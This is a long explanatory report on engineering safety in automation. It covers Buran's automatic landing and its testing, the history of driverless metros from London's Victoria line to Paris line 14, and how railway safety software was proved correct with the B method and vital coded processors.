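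All these paths led to the "key point", a position fixed in advance, 4 kilometres above the runway's extended centre line and 14.5 kilometres from the middle of the runway. From there Buran descended at an angle of about 20 degrees, dropping 50 to 60 metres per second, roughly ten times as fast as an airliner descends.

Buran's steep descent left it room to extend its glide. In a memoir republished by Military Review, an engineer who worked on the landing software puts Buran's ratio of lift to drag at 4.5 below the speed of sound, about half that of airliners of the time. A glider with that ratio descends at about 12.5 degrees. Buran came down more steeply because it kept its airbrake, a rudder that split into two halves, partly open. Closing the airbrake extended the glide enough to compensate for a headwind of up to 20 metres per second.

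At about 400 metres, roughly seven seconds from the ground at that rate of descent, the ship began to pull up. Its descent eased to a slope of 10 degrees and then to 2 degrees, shallower than an airliner's approach. The final flare began at 20 metres and followed an exponential curve, like the Trident's.

Buran's gyroscopes and accelerometers accumulated errors during the flight, so below an altitude of 40 kilometres its computer corrected them using distances to radio beacons on the ground. It used the three of the six beacons that gave the most precise position. A microwave beam guided the last part of the approach.

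### Landing after any two failures

According to Kirpischikov, Buran was required to land successfully after any two failures of its descent and landing systems. This is stricter than the fail-operational standard for airliners, which covers one failure.

Buran had four computers that made the same calculations and compared the results, according to buran.fr's *The Soviets spaceship's on-board computers*. If one disagreed with the other three, the system dropped it from the vote, and if a second then failed, the remaining two could still outvote it. If one of those two failed, they would disagree, and the system would shut one down at random, with a 50% chance of keeping the good one. All four computers also shared a clock, and its failure could have disabled them together, so the designers gave it five channels and required three to agree.

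Failures could also occur in the hydraulics, landing gear or wiring. Karimov's *Control of Onboard Complex of Equipment* describes the tables the computer used to diagnose these failures. For one hydraulic channel, three rows described normal operation, 17 described known faults, and the last row covered any combination of readings the engineers had not foreseen. Engineers simulated broken connections and distorted signals on a ground stand with the ship's real equipment to test every branch of the control programs.

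But four computers running the same program offer no protection against a mistake in it. For that the engineers relied on testing.

### 6,000 simulated landings and a few real ones

Balashov's *Problems and Methodology of Automatic Landing Complex Creation* describes tests that began with 6,000 landings simulated entirely by computer and became more realistic and more expensive.

| Test | Number | What was real |
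|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | 6,000 landings | Nothing |
| Full-scale equipment stand | 100–200 runs with random disturbances, 10–15 with severe ones | The onboard computers, sensors and control drives |
| Altered Tu-154 airliner | 60 automatic landings | The air, the runway and the radio guidance |
| Jet-powered copy of Buran, the "analogue" | At least 7–10 automatic landings | Almost everything except the journey from space |

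Only the simulation had enough runs to show how landings would vary with wind, sensor errors and the ship's aerodynamics. As with airliners, the other tests mainly served to check the simulation. Flights of the Tu-154 and the analogue showed how large the errors of the altimeters and radio beams were. The engineers checked their model of the control system against the stand and both aircraft, but they checked the model of the whole landing only against the stand and the analogue, because the Tu-154 is shaped differently from Buran. They also had to estimate how closely the analogue resembled Buran.

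To make the Tu-154 fly like Buran, engineers put a computer between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. The aircraft descended with its side engines in reverse thrust and varied the thrust of its middle engine to imitate Buran's airbrake. A second pilot could switch back to the normal controls. In *BURAN with a Crew on Board*, Bachurin recalls that the aircraft dived close to the ground during one automatic landing and would have crashed if the test pilot Alexander Shchukin had not intervened. Balashov doesn't mention the incident. Bachurin gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the fault was in the landing program or in the equipment that made the airliner fly like Buran.

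According to the software engineer's memoir, when a test revealed a problem, the programmers corrected it and put the new version through every level of testing again, starting with the simulation. This was slow, but it guarded against corrections that caused new problems.

### How many times did the analogue land itself?

The analogue had four jet engines, so it could take off under its own power. Pilots flew it to the key point by hand and set the engines to idle. From the fourth flight they practised Buran's steep approach, then handed control to the automatic system one channel at a time. On the sixth flight the system controlled the glide down to 100 metres, and on the eighth it controlled the aircraft through touchdown. On the tenth, on 16 February 1987, the pilots did not touch the controls from 4 kilometres to the end of the landing roll.

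Accounts of the programme give totals that can seem contradictory. Mikoyan counts 24 flights, 36 automatic approaches, 15 fully automatic landings and two more in which the pilots handled part of the landing roll. These totals are consistent if each of the 18 flights from the seventh onwards included two approaches, one that the pilots broke off at 15 to 20 metres and one that ended in a landing. That gives 36 approaches and 18 landings. The pilots switched the system off just before touchdown on the seventh flight, which leaves 17 landings, and handled part of the roll on the eighth and ninth, which leaves 15 that were fully automatic. The "seven automatic landings" sometimes quoted are those made by the end of the fourteenth flight. *BTS paves the way to the Soviet shuttle*, by Zak, gives the same main totals but follows Mikoyan's account so closely that it adds little independent support.

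After 14 flights the test pilots thought they had enough evidence. Their superiors ordered ten more, in which the pilots deliberately reached the key point too high or low, too fast or slow, or off course. The system corrected the error every time. Balashov reports that the analogue's touchdown points ranged from 252 metres short of the target to 379 metres beyond it. The specification allowed 700 metres short and 1,100 beyond, so the touchdowns spanned about a third of the permitted range.

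These results were impressive, but they covered only the last 4 kilometres of altitude. Above that height, no full-sized copy of Buran had flown the automatic descent before the orbital flight. The evidence for that part came from simulation, wind tunnels and small unmanned models launched by rocket into the upper atmosphere. Engineers drew corridors, or "tubes", that should contain the ship with a probability of 0.997, which leaves three descents in a thousand outside. Leaving a tube would not necessarily cause a crash, but 0.997 was a loose standard compared with the one-in-a-million limits for airliner touchdowns.

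### The 3% path

Buran took an unexpected path in the part of the descent that the analogue had never flown. It went round the northern cylinder. By Kirpischikov's figures, a ship arriving where Buran did at an altitude of 20 kilometres had a 3% chance of doing so and a 97% chance of going round the southern one.

On the ground, operators had drawn the expected paths on their radar screens in felt-tip pen, but had left out the one Buran took. They saw the ship swing almost perpendicular to the runway. Lukashevich writes that the flight directors first thought the control system had failed and that they should blow up the ship, which carried explosive charges for such an emergency. Mikoyan, who was responsible for the descent and landing, suggested waiting. buran.fr's *Last preparations* gives a calmer account, in which the controllers analysed the turn and concluded that the system had made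 no mistake. Mikoyan's paper on the test flights does not mention the episode, so it is hard to know how close they came to destroying a working spacecraft.

Buran kept turning, reached the key point and landed one second ahead of schedule. According to buran.fr, the turn got rid of surplus energy. Lukashevich considers it the best choice in the circumstances. Controllers had sent a MiG-25 to film the ship from the predicted meeting point, but because of the turn the two aircraft met head-on. The MiG's pilot had to put the plane into a spin to turn round in time.

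The engineers had tried to make sure that the program could find some path to the key point from anywhere within a permitted region at 20 kilometres, and had never relied on one particular path. In 6,000 simulated descents from that height, a path with a 3% chance would come up about 180 times, so the turn was unusual but still within what the designers had considered. However, Lukashevich attributes the 3% figure to analysis after the flight, and Kirpischikov doesn't date the calculation. The controllers may therefore not have known how unlikely the path was, or that it was possible at all.

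The better way to supervise the ship was therefore to check whether it still had the right amount of energy to reach the key point. Comparing it with a line on a screen was a poor check. In *Orbiter's Guidance and Control*, Trufakin describes displays for crewed flights that would show the ship's energy, the limits on either side of it, and how far the ship was likely to miss.

The method was trustworthy only under the conditions the engineers had designed it for, and Buran came close to the limit of those conditions. Between Mach 13 and Mach 2, its lift-to-drag ratio was 5 to 7% higher than predicted, at the upper limit of what the designers allowed. The program handled this deviation, but a somewhat larger one would have taken the ship outside the range they had studied. One successful flight is also little evidence of how often such a system would fail, a problem discussed in a later section.

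### How accurate was the landing?

Two weeks after the flight, the head of the Soviet space agency said that Buran had landed 1.5 metres from the planned point (*Soviet Shuttle Almost Right on Money*, Los Angeles Times, 1988). Lukashevich more believably puts the landing 190 metres short of that point and 9.4 metres to the right of the centre line. He explains that the ship touched down near the runway's ordinary aircraft markings, which people in the excitement mistook for Buran's own target, a white diamond further along.

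This was still well within the limit of 38 metres to either side. The wind blew at 36 degrees to the runway, giving a crosswind of about 9 metres per second. Buran's limit was 15, while Lukashevich puts the American shuttle's at 8.

Buran's braking parachutes opened late because the ship landed so gently, sinking at 0.3 metres per second. They were supposed to open when the landing gear compressed under the ship's weight. The analogue had landed harder, so its parachutes had opened almost at once, while Buran's took 9.2 seconds. The delay did no harm on a long runway, but it shows that tests on a closely similar vehicle can still miss a problem.

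The left wing had more serious damage. Three adjacent heat-shield tiles had come off, and hot gas had burned through the metal behind them. Earlier tests had covered the loss of only one tile at a time. The day after the landing, Soviet officials were considering bringing forward a crewed flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elated Soviets May Plan Earlier Manned Shuttle Flight*. Buran never flew again, and the programme closed in 1993.

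### The American shuttle

The American shuttle also landed as a glider, at about 346 km/h (NASA, 2023), and it too had an automatic landing system. *Space Shuttle autoland design* (Tsikalas, 1982) describes an approach much like Buran's, with a 19-degree slope, then a 1.5-degree slope and a flare. The designers kept the path close to one a pilot would fly so that a pilot could take over more safely.

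Taking over from the automatic system was difficult. On the third shuttle flight, in March 1982, the system flew the approach until the commander took control, as planned, at 125 feet (38 metres). The shuttle was on course, but NASA's *Space Shuttle Automatic Landing Capabilities* (1992) records that he had trouble getting "into the loop" and that an uncomfortable situation developed. Charles Bolden, an astronaut who had helped develop the procedures, had advised against the plan. In AmericaSpace's *‘Just Unreal What It Had Done’* (2017), he points out that a person returning from space has impaired balance and reactions and would have to take over at the most demanding moment.

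Soviet engineers reached a similar conclusion from the analogue. On some flights its pilots over-corrected and set off oscillations. Trufakin identifies the switch from automatic to manual control during the first pull-up as the most critical moment for these oscillations. He recommends switching above 350 metres, about nine times the height at which the American commander took over.

A crew can avoid such a late takeover by taking control early or by letting the automatic system finish the landing. Soviet engineers tested fully automatic landing until they were willing to fly without a crew. NASA had its crews take control early and never tested its automatic system through to touchdown. By 1992 it was planning longer missions, which made the astronauts' condition on landing more of a concern, and its engineers recommended testing the system until the wheels stopped. NASA later prepared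 a cable that would let an orbiter land empty if its crew had to stay in orbit and wait for rescue, but never had to use it. Crews still flew every shuttle landing until the programme ended in 2011.

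## How did metro trains come to run without drivers?

A metro train that develops a fault can stop and wait for help, which neither Buran nor an airliner could do. The rails steer it, so the controller only has to manage its speed. Metros usually run in tunnels or behind fences, without road crossings, so the main moving hazard is another train. Signalling equipment already detects where the other trains are. Engineers can work out the highest speed from which a train could still stop in time at any point on the line, and a train that exceeds that speed has to brake.

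False alarms also do less harm on a railway than in an aircraft. A VC10 lost its backup each time a monitor disconnected a healthy autopilot, but when a metro train stops unnecessarily, its passengers are usually just late. Railway engineers could therefore build equipment that braked the train whenever a signal was missing.

### Driving and protection

Stockholm's underground already had equipment that showed drivers the permitted speed and braked the train if they ignored it. After using it for 14 years, the operator's engineers were willing to rely on it entirely for the line's safety, according to a conference paper abstracted in Railway Signaling & Communications' *Automatic Train Operation* (1965). The "automatic pilot" they tested from 1963 therefore replaced only the driver's handling of the train. If the train went too fast, the older equipment would still brake it.

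London Transport built one system to drive the train and another to stop it when its speed or spacing is unsafe. Engineers now call these automatic train operation and automatic train protection, respectively.

The driving part took commands from short lengths of rail, about 3 metres long, at fixed places on the line. Each carried an alternating current whose frequency represented a speed, at 100 cycles per second for every mile per hour. A generator on one of the train's motors produced a current on the same scale. While the train received 127 cycles from the rail, a counter on board counted the cycles from its generator. If the command was 30 mph (48 km/h) and the train was doing 33, the count came to about 140 and the train braked harder. If the train was too slow, it eased the brakes. A series of these commands brought it to a stop at the platform.

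Because the commands came only at certain places, London Transport's chief signal engineer, Robert Dell, and chief mechanical engineer, A. W. Manser, did not regard this part as fail-safe. They added a protection system that needed a continuous signal. It sent pulses of current through the rails, and coils ahead of the train's front wheels picked them up. The pulse rate depended on how much track was clear. Smith (1966), in *Victoria Line Signalling Principles*, gives the codes for London's new line:

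| Pulses per minute | Track ahead | Effect on the train |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | Clear for the stopping distance from full speed | No speed restriction |
| 270 | Clear for the stopping distance from 40 km/h | Runs at about 35 km/h; emergency brakes above 40 |
| 180 | Signal at danger | As above, but with the motors off |
| 120, or none | Too little clear track, or a fault | Emergency brakes |

An electric current held a valve on the train closed. If the codes stopped or a wire broke, the current stopped, and the valve opened and applied the emergency brakes.

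The dangerous fault was a code that was too high, so the engineers used a swinging pendulum to time every code except the fastest. If the pendulum's spring cracked, the pendulum would swing more slowly and produce a more restrictive code, so their reasoning did not depend on knowing how often springs crack. The pendulum's weight contained the magnets that kept it moving, so the code would stop if the weight fell off.

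When a colleague asked whether a failed code generator should switch automatically to a lower code, Smith opposed the idea. Trains would keep running, but nobody would know that the equipment had failed, just as nobody would know if an airliner's unchecked backup autopilot had failed.

### How close can two trains run?

London Transport kept a stretch of empty track, called an overlap, beyond each point where a train might have to stop. It had to be long enough for the emergency brakes to stop a train that went too far. On level track, with a safety margin of 30%, its length was

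overlap = 1.3 × v²/2a,

where v is the train's speed and a is its deceleration. In tunnels Smith took a as 12% of gravity, or about 1.18 metres per second squared. A train at 40 km/h (11.2 metres per second) then needs about 69 metres. At 80 km/h it needs four times as much, about 276 metres.

A following train could therefore get much closer to an occupied platform if the protection system first made sure the train had slowed down. As the train in front pulled out, it cleared one short overlap after another, and the next train moved up behind it. Smith's design allowed a train every 82 seconds, including a 30-second stop. In practice the line ran 28 trains an hour, or one every 129 seconds, until an upgrade finished in 2012.

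Separating the driving equipment from the protection units also made the driving equipment easier to change. *Victoria Line* (O'Flaherty, Jones and Glover, 2019) reports that by 2003 London Underground had replaced the driving equipment twice but was still using the original protection units, which would have taken considerable effort to upgrade. A mistake in the new driving equipment could make a train late or uncomfortable, but the protection units would still limit its speed.

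The arrangement depended on the protection system, and the evidence that it would work was incomplete. The Victoria line's trains were to use solid-state circuits in place of the relays in the trial trains, so the trial had not tested these circuits. In the discussion of Smith's paper, an engineer, H. W. Hadaway, asked what made them fail-safe. Smith, who worked on the signalling, admitted that he did not know much about them. His answer doesn't mean that the circuits were unsafe, but Hadaway had good reason to ask. He argued that engineers had to judge the safety of the complete system, not just one department's share of it. Accidents in Osaka and Washington, covered in a later section, show what can happen when an automatic train does not stop as intended.

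### From one train to a whole line

London Transport began experiments in 1962. In April 1963 a single automatic train started carrying passengers on a short section of the District line. Hansard (1963) records that the government's Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways had examined and tested the equipment and was satisfied that the trial did not endanger the public.

A year later, on 5 April 1964, automatic trains took over the passenger service between Hainault and Woodford, on the edge of the Central line. The section had five stations and needed only four trains, but it included junctions, speed restrictions and places where trains reversed. By 13 June the trains had covered 94,052 car-miles, equivalent to a four-car train travelling about 38,000 kilometres. As with early automatic landings, this was too little to measure the rate of rare accidents. In three tests at different approach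 speeds, the train stopped between 0.3 and 2.4 metres from the calculated point.

The transport minister corrected a member of Parliament who called these trains "driverless". According to Hansard (1964), each had an operator at the front who kept a lookout, worked the doors and could take control. The operator had to press two buttons to start the train, which guarded against an accidental start. The buttons worked only if the train was stationary, its doors were closed and it was receiving the 420 code.

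The Victoria line opened in 1968 with the same division of work. If the automatic driving failed, the operator could drive at up to 35 km/h, or 16 km/h if no code was reaching the train. Above those speeds the emergency brakes came on, so the protection system limited the human driver too.

An operator aboard also helped in conditions that the equipment could not detect. On one or two days a year, Stockholm had a type of snow that made it hard for trains to stop at the right place. The operator could turn a switch to make the automatic pilot brake earlier and more gently. Without an operator, a sensor or someone in a control room would have to detect the snow.

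### Grades of automation

Railway engineers now distinguish five grades of automation:

| Grade | How the train runs | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver controls it by sight, without automatic protection | Driver |
| 1 | A driver controls it, with automatic protection | Driver |
| 2 | It drives itself between stations | Driver in the cab, who watches the track and usually works the doors |
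| 3 | It drives itself with nobody in the cab | Attendant, who helps with doors and emergencies |
| 4 | It runs unattended, including the doors | None needed |

The Victoria line is grade 2. At grade 3, nobody watches the track ahead, and at grade 4 there may be nobody aboard to help passengers. Each step requires the metro operator to find another way of doing work that a person did, though neither makes the train much harder to drive.

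### Kobe, Lille and Paris

Kobe's Port Island Line opened in February 1981, linking the city centre to an artificial island. *An Update of the ATS and AFC Systems for Kobe Portliner* (Yamamoto and Nakazumi, 2012) calls it the world's first driverless people mover. The website Japan Trains Live says that attendants still rode on the trains at first. If so, Lille has a better claim to the first unattended metro.

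Lille's system, called VAL, ran small trains on their own concrete track. The US government's *Interim Assessment of the VAL Automated Guideway Transit System* (Anagnostopoulos, 1981) describes a planned line of 12.7 kilometres and 17 stations, and the results of demonstration tests in August 1980. The first segment had been ready for trains since September 1979, according to *Line 1 (Lille Metro)*. Passenger service began on 25 April 1983, so engineers had more than three years to run trains before the public depended on them. The whole line opened a year later, with doors along every platform.

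In Lille, control-room staff choose a programme for the day, and the system starts up the trains and assigns their journeys. Railway Technology reports that each train sends the control room data every two seconds. Staff can intervene in an emergency but do not drive the trains remotely in normal service.

Paris opened line 14 on 15 October 1998, with full-sized trains running unattended through the city centre. The operator, RATP, had been using mathematical proof on safety-critical train software since the late 1980s (Bonvoisin, 2017, *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*). The next section explains how this worked.

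### What else did the driver do?

Driving was only part of the job. Unattended lines divide the rest between equipment and staff elsewhere:

| Driver's task | What typically replaces it |
|---|---|
| Watching for people on the track | Platform doors, fences and video |
| Checking the doors before leaving | Door sensors, and circuits that prevent the train from starting with a door open |
| Noticing smoke or equipment faults | Detectors and data sent to the control room |
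| Informing and calming passengers | Intercoms, loudspeakers and control-room staff |
| Restarting a failed train | Remote commands, or staff who travel to the train |
| Leading an evacuation | Instructions from the control room, walkways and staff sent to the train |

Platform doors made the driver's lookout less necessary by keeping people away from the track, so engineers did not have to build a machine that could recognise someone who had fallen in front of a train. But removing the driver this way gave the safety equipment more to do. The train has to line up with the platform doors, and nobody must be caught between them and the train's own doors when it leaves. A train that stopped two metres from its mark on the Victoria line was a nuisance for the operator to deal with, whereas on a line with platform doors, equipment has to check the train's position before any doors open.

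A mishap on the Victoria line in July 2011 shows why the check on the doors matters. A train left Warren Street with all its platform-side doors open. An automatic system closed them once the train reached 8 km/h, but by then the first car had entered the tunnel. The operator noticed something was wrong and stopped the train. On an unattended line, equipment has to prevent a train from leaving with its doors open.

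Evacuation is harder to automate. A controller can speak to everyone on a train but cannot help an injured passenger off it. London's older Tube lines also lack escape routes designed for passengers to use alone, so staff would have to lead them out. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, an RATP subsidiary that runs automated lines, recommends rehearsing crises repeatedly because incidents on driverless trains can escalate quickly. It also describes visible staff as reassuring to passengers. A later section covers acceptance by passengers and unions.

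### Converting a line that is already open

Line 14 was new, so its engineers could plan the stations, trains and signalling together. Line 1, also in Paris, was a busy older line on which trains had run automatically under a driver's supervision since 1972. When RATP converted the line to unattended operation in the early 2010s, it had to fit platform doors in working stations and introduce driverless trains alongside trains that still had drivers.

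Driverless trains and trains with drivers could share the track because a safe distance depends on a train's position, speed and brakes, whether or not a person is driving. The signalling still had to locate every train, including those without the new equipment. UITP, the international public transport association, considers the conversions in Paris and Nuremberg pioneering and says that more existing lines are now being converted.

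O'Flaherty and colleagues, who work for the signalling supplier Siemens, describe how the Victoria line later mixed two generations of trains. The old trains still used codes in the rails, while the new ones received instructions by radio. The original 1960s interlocking, the machinery that prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting routes, was the final authority for both. Engineers first tested one new train outside passenger hours, then ran old and new trains together before letting passengers board the new ones. The line still has operators in the cab.

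When RATP renewed line 14's automatic system, it switched all the trains over at once after 2,500 hours of tests. Either method needs time for tests on the real line. Many metros run for close to 20 hours a day, and RATP Dev warns that tests can use up the few hours left for maintenance. A rushed programme could therefore make the existing line less reliable while engineers prepare the new system.

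### Unattended lines today

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one unattended metro line, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). About 115 of the world's 831 metro lines (14%) were unattended, and they totalled 2,279 kilometres. Five years earlier, there were 64 unattended lines totalling 1,026 kilometres. Riyadh has opened six more since the end of 2023.

The driverless metro network has grown fast, but more slowly than operators planned. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) projected that its length at the end of 2018 would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects stayed on schedule, but it grew by a factor of 2.2. RATP Dev now cites a forecast that the network will double by 2030, which may also be optimistic because projects can fall behind schedule.

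### Why main lines lag behind

In 1968 a British minister said that automatic trains would run on the Victoria line, while British Rail was still experimenting with systems for its "more complex needs" (Hansard, 1968). Main lines have since adopted automatic driving, but usually with a driver watching. Thameslink trains have run automatically through central London since 2018. Europe has a common specification for this supervised driving, known as grade 2. Engineers are still testing the higher grades on regional lines.

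Main lines are harder to automate than metros. They have level crossings, and animals, fallen trees and trespassers can get onto the track. A national railway can't fence every kilometre or put doors on every country platform. Freight and passenger trains also brake differently, and a train may stop a long way from the nearest member of staff. Unattended trains can work outside cities if one company controls enough of the system. The mining company Rio Tinto runs them on its own freight railways in Western Australia.

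It is also unclear how well a system would have to watch the track to replace the driver. A train braking from 160 km/h at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 1.2 kilometres to stop. A driver often cannot see that far, so even an attentive one will hit some obstacles. But the driver can still slow the train, sound the horn, warn other trains and check what it has hit. Engineers have to decide which of these a camera system must do, and how reliably.

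Learned systems are an obvious candidate for recognising obstacles, but they bring back a problem that metro engineers had largely avoided. Nobody can briefly describe everything that might be lying on a country railway, whereas the Victoria line's protection system needed only the train's speed and a code from the rails.

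## How was the software of a driverless metro proved correct?

The Victoria line's engineers could consider what would happen if a spring cracked or a wire broke, and design the equipment so that the train would brake. Software needs a different safety argument because a program doesn't wear out, but one wrong line can let a train go too fast every time the same conditions occur.

This problem arose in Paris on line A of the RER, the regional express network. The line was so crowded that trains needed to run every two minutes instead of every two and a half, which was too close for the traditional signals. A consortium led by the manufacturer GEC Alsthom built SACEM, a computerised train protection system that entered service in 1988 and reached the two-minute interval in May 1989. It was the first French railway system in which safety depended on software.

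### Bugs that the tests had missed

SACEM behaved unsafely in tests on the line after engineers had finished the planned validation, according to Bonvoisin of RATP. Software experts then tried to prove the program correct by hand and found safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed.

The developers gave a somewhat different history in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993). Pierre Chapront, an engineering manager at GEC Alsthom, said he chose proof in about 1980, long before any site tests, because nobody could test such a new system exhaustively. The two accounts may be compatible, because the engineers checked SACEM by proof twice.

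The engineers first used a method devised by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each procedure in the program, they wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what would be true afterwards, then proved that the code led from one to the other. The proofs uncovered bugs, some of them dangerous, but the method was cumbersome, and the engineers did not know whether the separately proved pieces were consistent with each other. RATP therefore asked for a second check. One group rewrote the specification from the top and worked down, while another worked up from the code until the two met. They found 15 to 20 differences.

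The work took about 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of safety-critical code, or 13 hours a line. It covered only the main functions and did not reduce testing. Even so, it convinced RATP, which in 1993 paid for the development of Atelier B, a software tool for the method used in the second check. In 1995 RATP required Matra, its supplier for the driverless line 14, to use that method for the train protection software. By 2016, RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM's 26 years of operation.

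### The B method, step by step

Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the experts who had worked on SACEM, invented the B method. Using this method, engineers turn requirements written in ordinary language into an abstract model, which consists of data, the operations that can change the data, and invariants, the properties that must always hold. They then rewrite the model in stages, a process called refinement, until it is detailed enough to translate into code. At each stage, a tool generates a list of lemmas, or "proof obligations". If all are true, the new version respects the invariants and does only what the previous version allowed.

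Suppose a line has six blocks, sections of track that may hold only one train at a time. Train A is in block a, train B is in block b, and trains move only towards higher numbers. The invariant is

a ≠ b.

A starts in block 1 and B in block 4. The operation that moves A forward is

if a < 6 and a + 1 ≠ b, replace a with a + 1.

One lemma is that the invariant holds at the start, which is true because 1 ≠ 4. Another is that moving A preserves it, meaning that if a ≠ b and a + 1 ≠ b, then A's new block is not B's. A similar lemma covers moving B. Since the invariant is true at the start and no move can make it false, the trains never share a block, however long the program runs. Testing could show this only for the sequences of moves tested.

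If the engineer had forgotten to check the next block, the second lemma would read "if a ≠ b, then a + 1 ≠ b". This is false when A is in block 3 and B is in block 4, so the proof would fail and lead the engineer to the missing condition.

The code might keep a table showing which blocks are occupied. The engineer links the table to the abstract model with another invariant: occupied[i] is true exactly when i = a or i = b. The operation then becomes

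if a < 6 and occupied[a + 1] is false, set occupied[a] to false, set occupied[a + 1] to true, and replace a with a + 1.

The tool generates new lemmas for this version. One is that the code moves A only when the abstract model would allow it, which holds because a block marked as free contains neither train. Another is that the table is still right after the move. This depends on the original invariant, since marking A's old block as free would be wrong if B were in it too. A further lemma is that the program never looks up occupied[7], which does not exist.

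Yet this program could cause a collision. The model moves a train from one block to the next instantly, whereas a real train takes time to cross the boundary. When B moves from block 4 to block 5, the program marks block 4 as free while B's rear cars are still there, so A may enter from block 3. All the lemmas are true, but the model does not match the railway. To correct it, the engineer would have to include train length and free a block only once a detector showed that the rear of the train had left.

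Line 14's software tracked its trains in more detail. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) explains that the software divided the track into "virtual blocks". In every cycle it worked out which blocks might be occupied, using electrical detectors in the track, optical barriers, the trains' own position reports and the result of the previous cycle. It then gave each automatic train a target point that it must not pass. The software also had to allow for trains with human drivers, who could ignore a stop signal.

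RATP's Pierre Chartier gives two of the safety properties in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (2007). The first is that a train may have a target only if it has the automatic equipment, is in automatic mode and has a known location. Engineers can prove this from the program alone. The second is that the trains' calculated positions must agree with their real positions, which nobody can prove without assumptions about the sensors.

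### 27,800 lemmas

Line 14's model had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines of B. It generated 27,800 lemmas, and the engineers proved them all. The tool proved most of them automatically, but people had to guide it through 8.1%, or roughly 2,250, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026). The engineers then generated 86,000 lines of code in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work.

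The number of lemmas indicates the size of the job but not its difficulty, since many lemmas in such projects are as simple as 1 ≠ 4. The amount of manual proof is a better measure of the effort, and it soon fell. The software for a later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, near Paris, needed 43,610 lemmas, but only 3.3% of them, about 1,400, required manual proof.

Matra's engineers relied on the proofs instead of the usual separate tests of each proved component. They tested only how the components worked together and how the whole system behaved. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), a paper on the Atelier B website, nobody found a bug after the proofs, whether in these tests, in trials on the line or in service. The safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification.

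RATP's own validation team worked separately from Matra and used different methods. It built 23 models of the software's functions and used them to judge the results of more than 5,000 tests, which it ran on the real equipment connected to a simulator. Boulanger and Gallardo report that the team made 400 criticisms of the specifications on safety grounds and found 110 anomalies across three versions of the safety-critical software. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

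These accounts do not necessarily conflict. RATP's team worked alongside the development, so it may have found some anomalies before Matra completed the proofs. In other cases, the software may have matched its formal specification, but the specification was wrong. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many anomalies were of each kind. The report of "no bug after the proofs" does not show that the B method produced faultless software at the first attempt, or that the second team was unnecessary.

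RATP's later projects allow a more direct comparison between proof and testing. European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring every supplier to use B, so in 2010 it began applying proof to finished software, however it had been written. Bonvoisin reports that this revealed unsafe bugs every time, in software that had already been through validation. Validation by proof also took roughly a quarter less work than testing.

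Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Bonvoisin, Chartier, Boulanger and Gallardo all wrote about RATP's own projects. The history by ter Beek and colleagues has university authors, but also one from ClearSy, which develops Atelier B. Craigen and colleagues were outsiders, but they relied on interviews with GEC Alsthom and RATP. Reports of bugs are more persuasive than reports of success, because an operator or supplier gains little by inventing dangerous faults in its own trains.

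### A check code on every number

A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. But a stray electrical pulse can change a number in memory, and a faulty compiler can translate correct source code into incorrect machine instructions. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues at ClearSy caution in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that software developed with the B method is not safe by itself, because its safety also depends on the hardware.

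SACEM and line 14 used a vital coded processor, which attaches a check code to each value. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, compares it to casting out nines, a way of checking a multiplication by comparing remainders after division by nine. The processor used a much larger number, called the key, in place of nine.

In a simplified version, the computer stores each number x as

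A × x + s,

where A is the key and s is a signature that identifies the variable. *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction* (2016) credits the signatures to Forin, an engineer who described the coded processor in 1989. The real processor kept the value and its check code side by side, but the principle is the same.

Suppose the key is 97 and the program adds 12 and 30. The first number has signature 5, so the computer stores it as 97 × 12 + 5 = 1,169. It stores the second, which has signature 11, as 97 × 30 + 11 = 2,921. The stored values add up to 4,090, which is 97 × 42 + 16. Dividing by 97 gives the answer, 42, and a remainder of 16, which is the sum of the signatures, 5 + 11. Engineers can work out this remainder before the train runs, because it doesn't depend on the values being added.

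| What happens | Stored result | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 4,090 | 16 |
| One bit of the result flips | 4,091 | 17 |
| The computer fetches a different variable, with value 7 and signature 23 | 1,871 | 28 |
| The computer subtracts instead of adding | −1,752 | 91 |

Each of these faults gives the wrong remainder. A check without signatures would miss the third, since 7 is a valid number and the computer added it correctly. The processor also included a date in the check code to catch a value left over from an earlier cycle. A separate controller compared the results with reference signatures in permanent memory, and if they did not match, the system went to its restrictive state and the train braked.

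A special tool calculated the reference signatures from the source code, without using the compiler. If the compiler turned an addition into a subtraction, the train's computer would produce a remainder of 91, which would not match the controller's reference value of 16. A compiler fault could therefore go undetected only if the signature tool happened to make a matching mistake. RATP did not have to certify the compiler, and nobody had to write a second version of the program for comparison.

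*Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006), written for Siemens after it had taken over Matra's transport business, states that the processor detects any error caused by the compiler or the hardware, although a few can escape. In the example, a random error has about a one in 97 chance of producing the right remainder. The real keys were 32 or 48 bits, which reduces the chance to about one in 4 billion or one in 280 trillion. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per hour for the processor alone, and 10⁻⁹ once communication between train and track is included.

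*Pointing in the Right Direction* (2018) reports that adding signatures for checking increases computing time by an average of 90% over the simpler code without them. The method also suits trains better than aircraft, which cannot simply stop after an error.

The low failure rates don't account for mistakes in the program. If an engineer writes the wrong braking formula, the processor calculates the wrong answer as programmed, and every signature still matches. Proof was meant to catch those mistakes, and the check codes were meant to catch faults in running the proved program.

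### Requirements, track data and timing

The proofs began with the formal specification, so people had to check that it matched the requirements in ordinary language. RATP's 400 criticisms of the specifications suggest that there were many problems to find at this stage. A second, independent team helps, but Schön points out that both teams usually work from the same functional specification. If it leaves out a danger, both teams may miss it.

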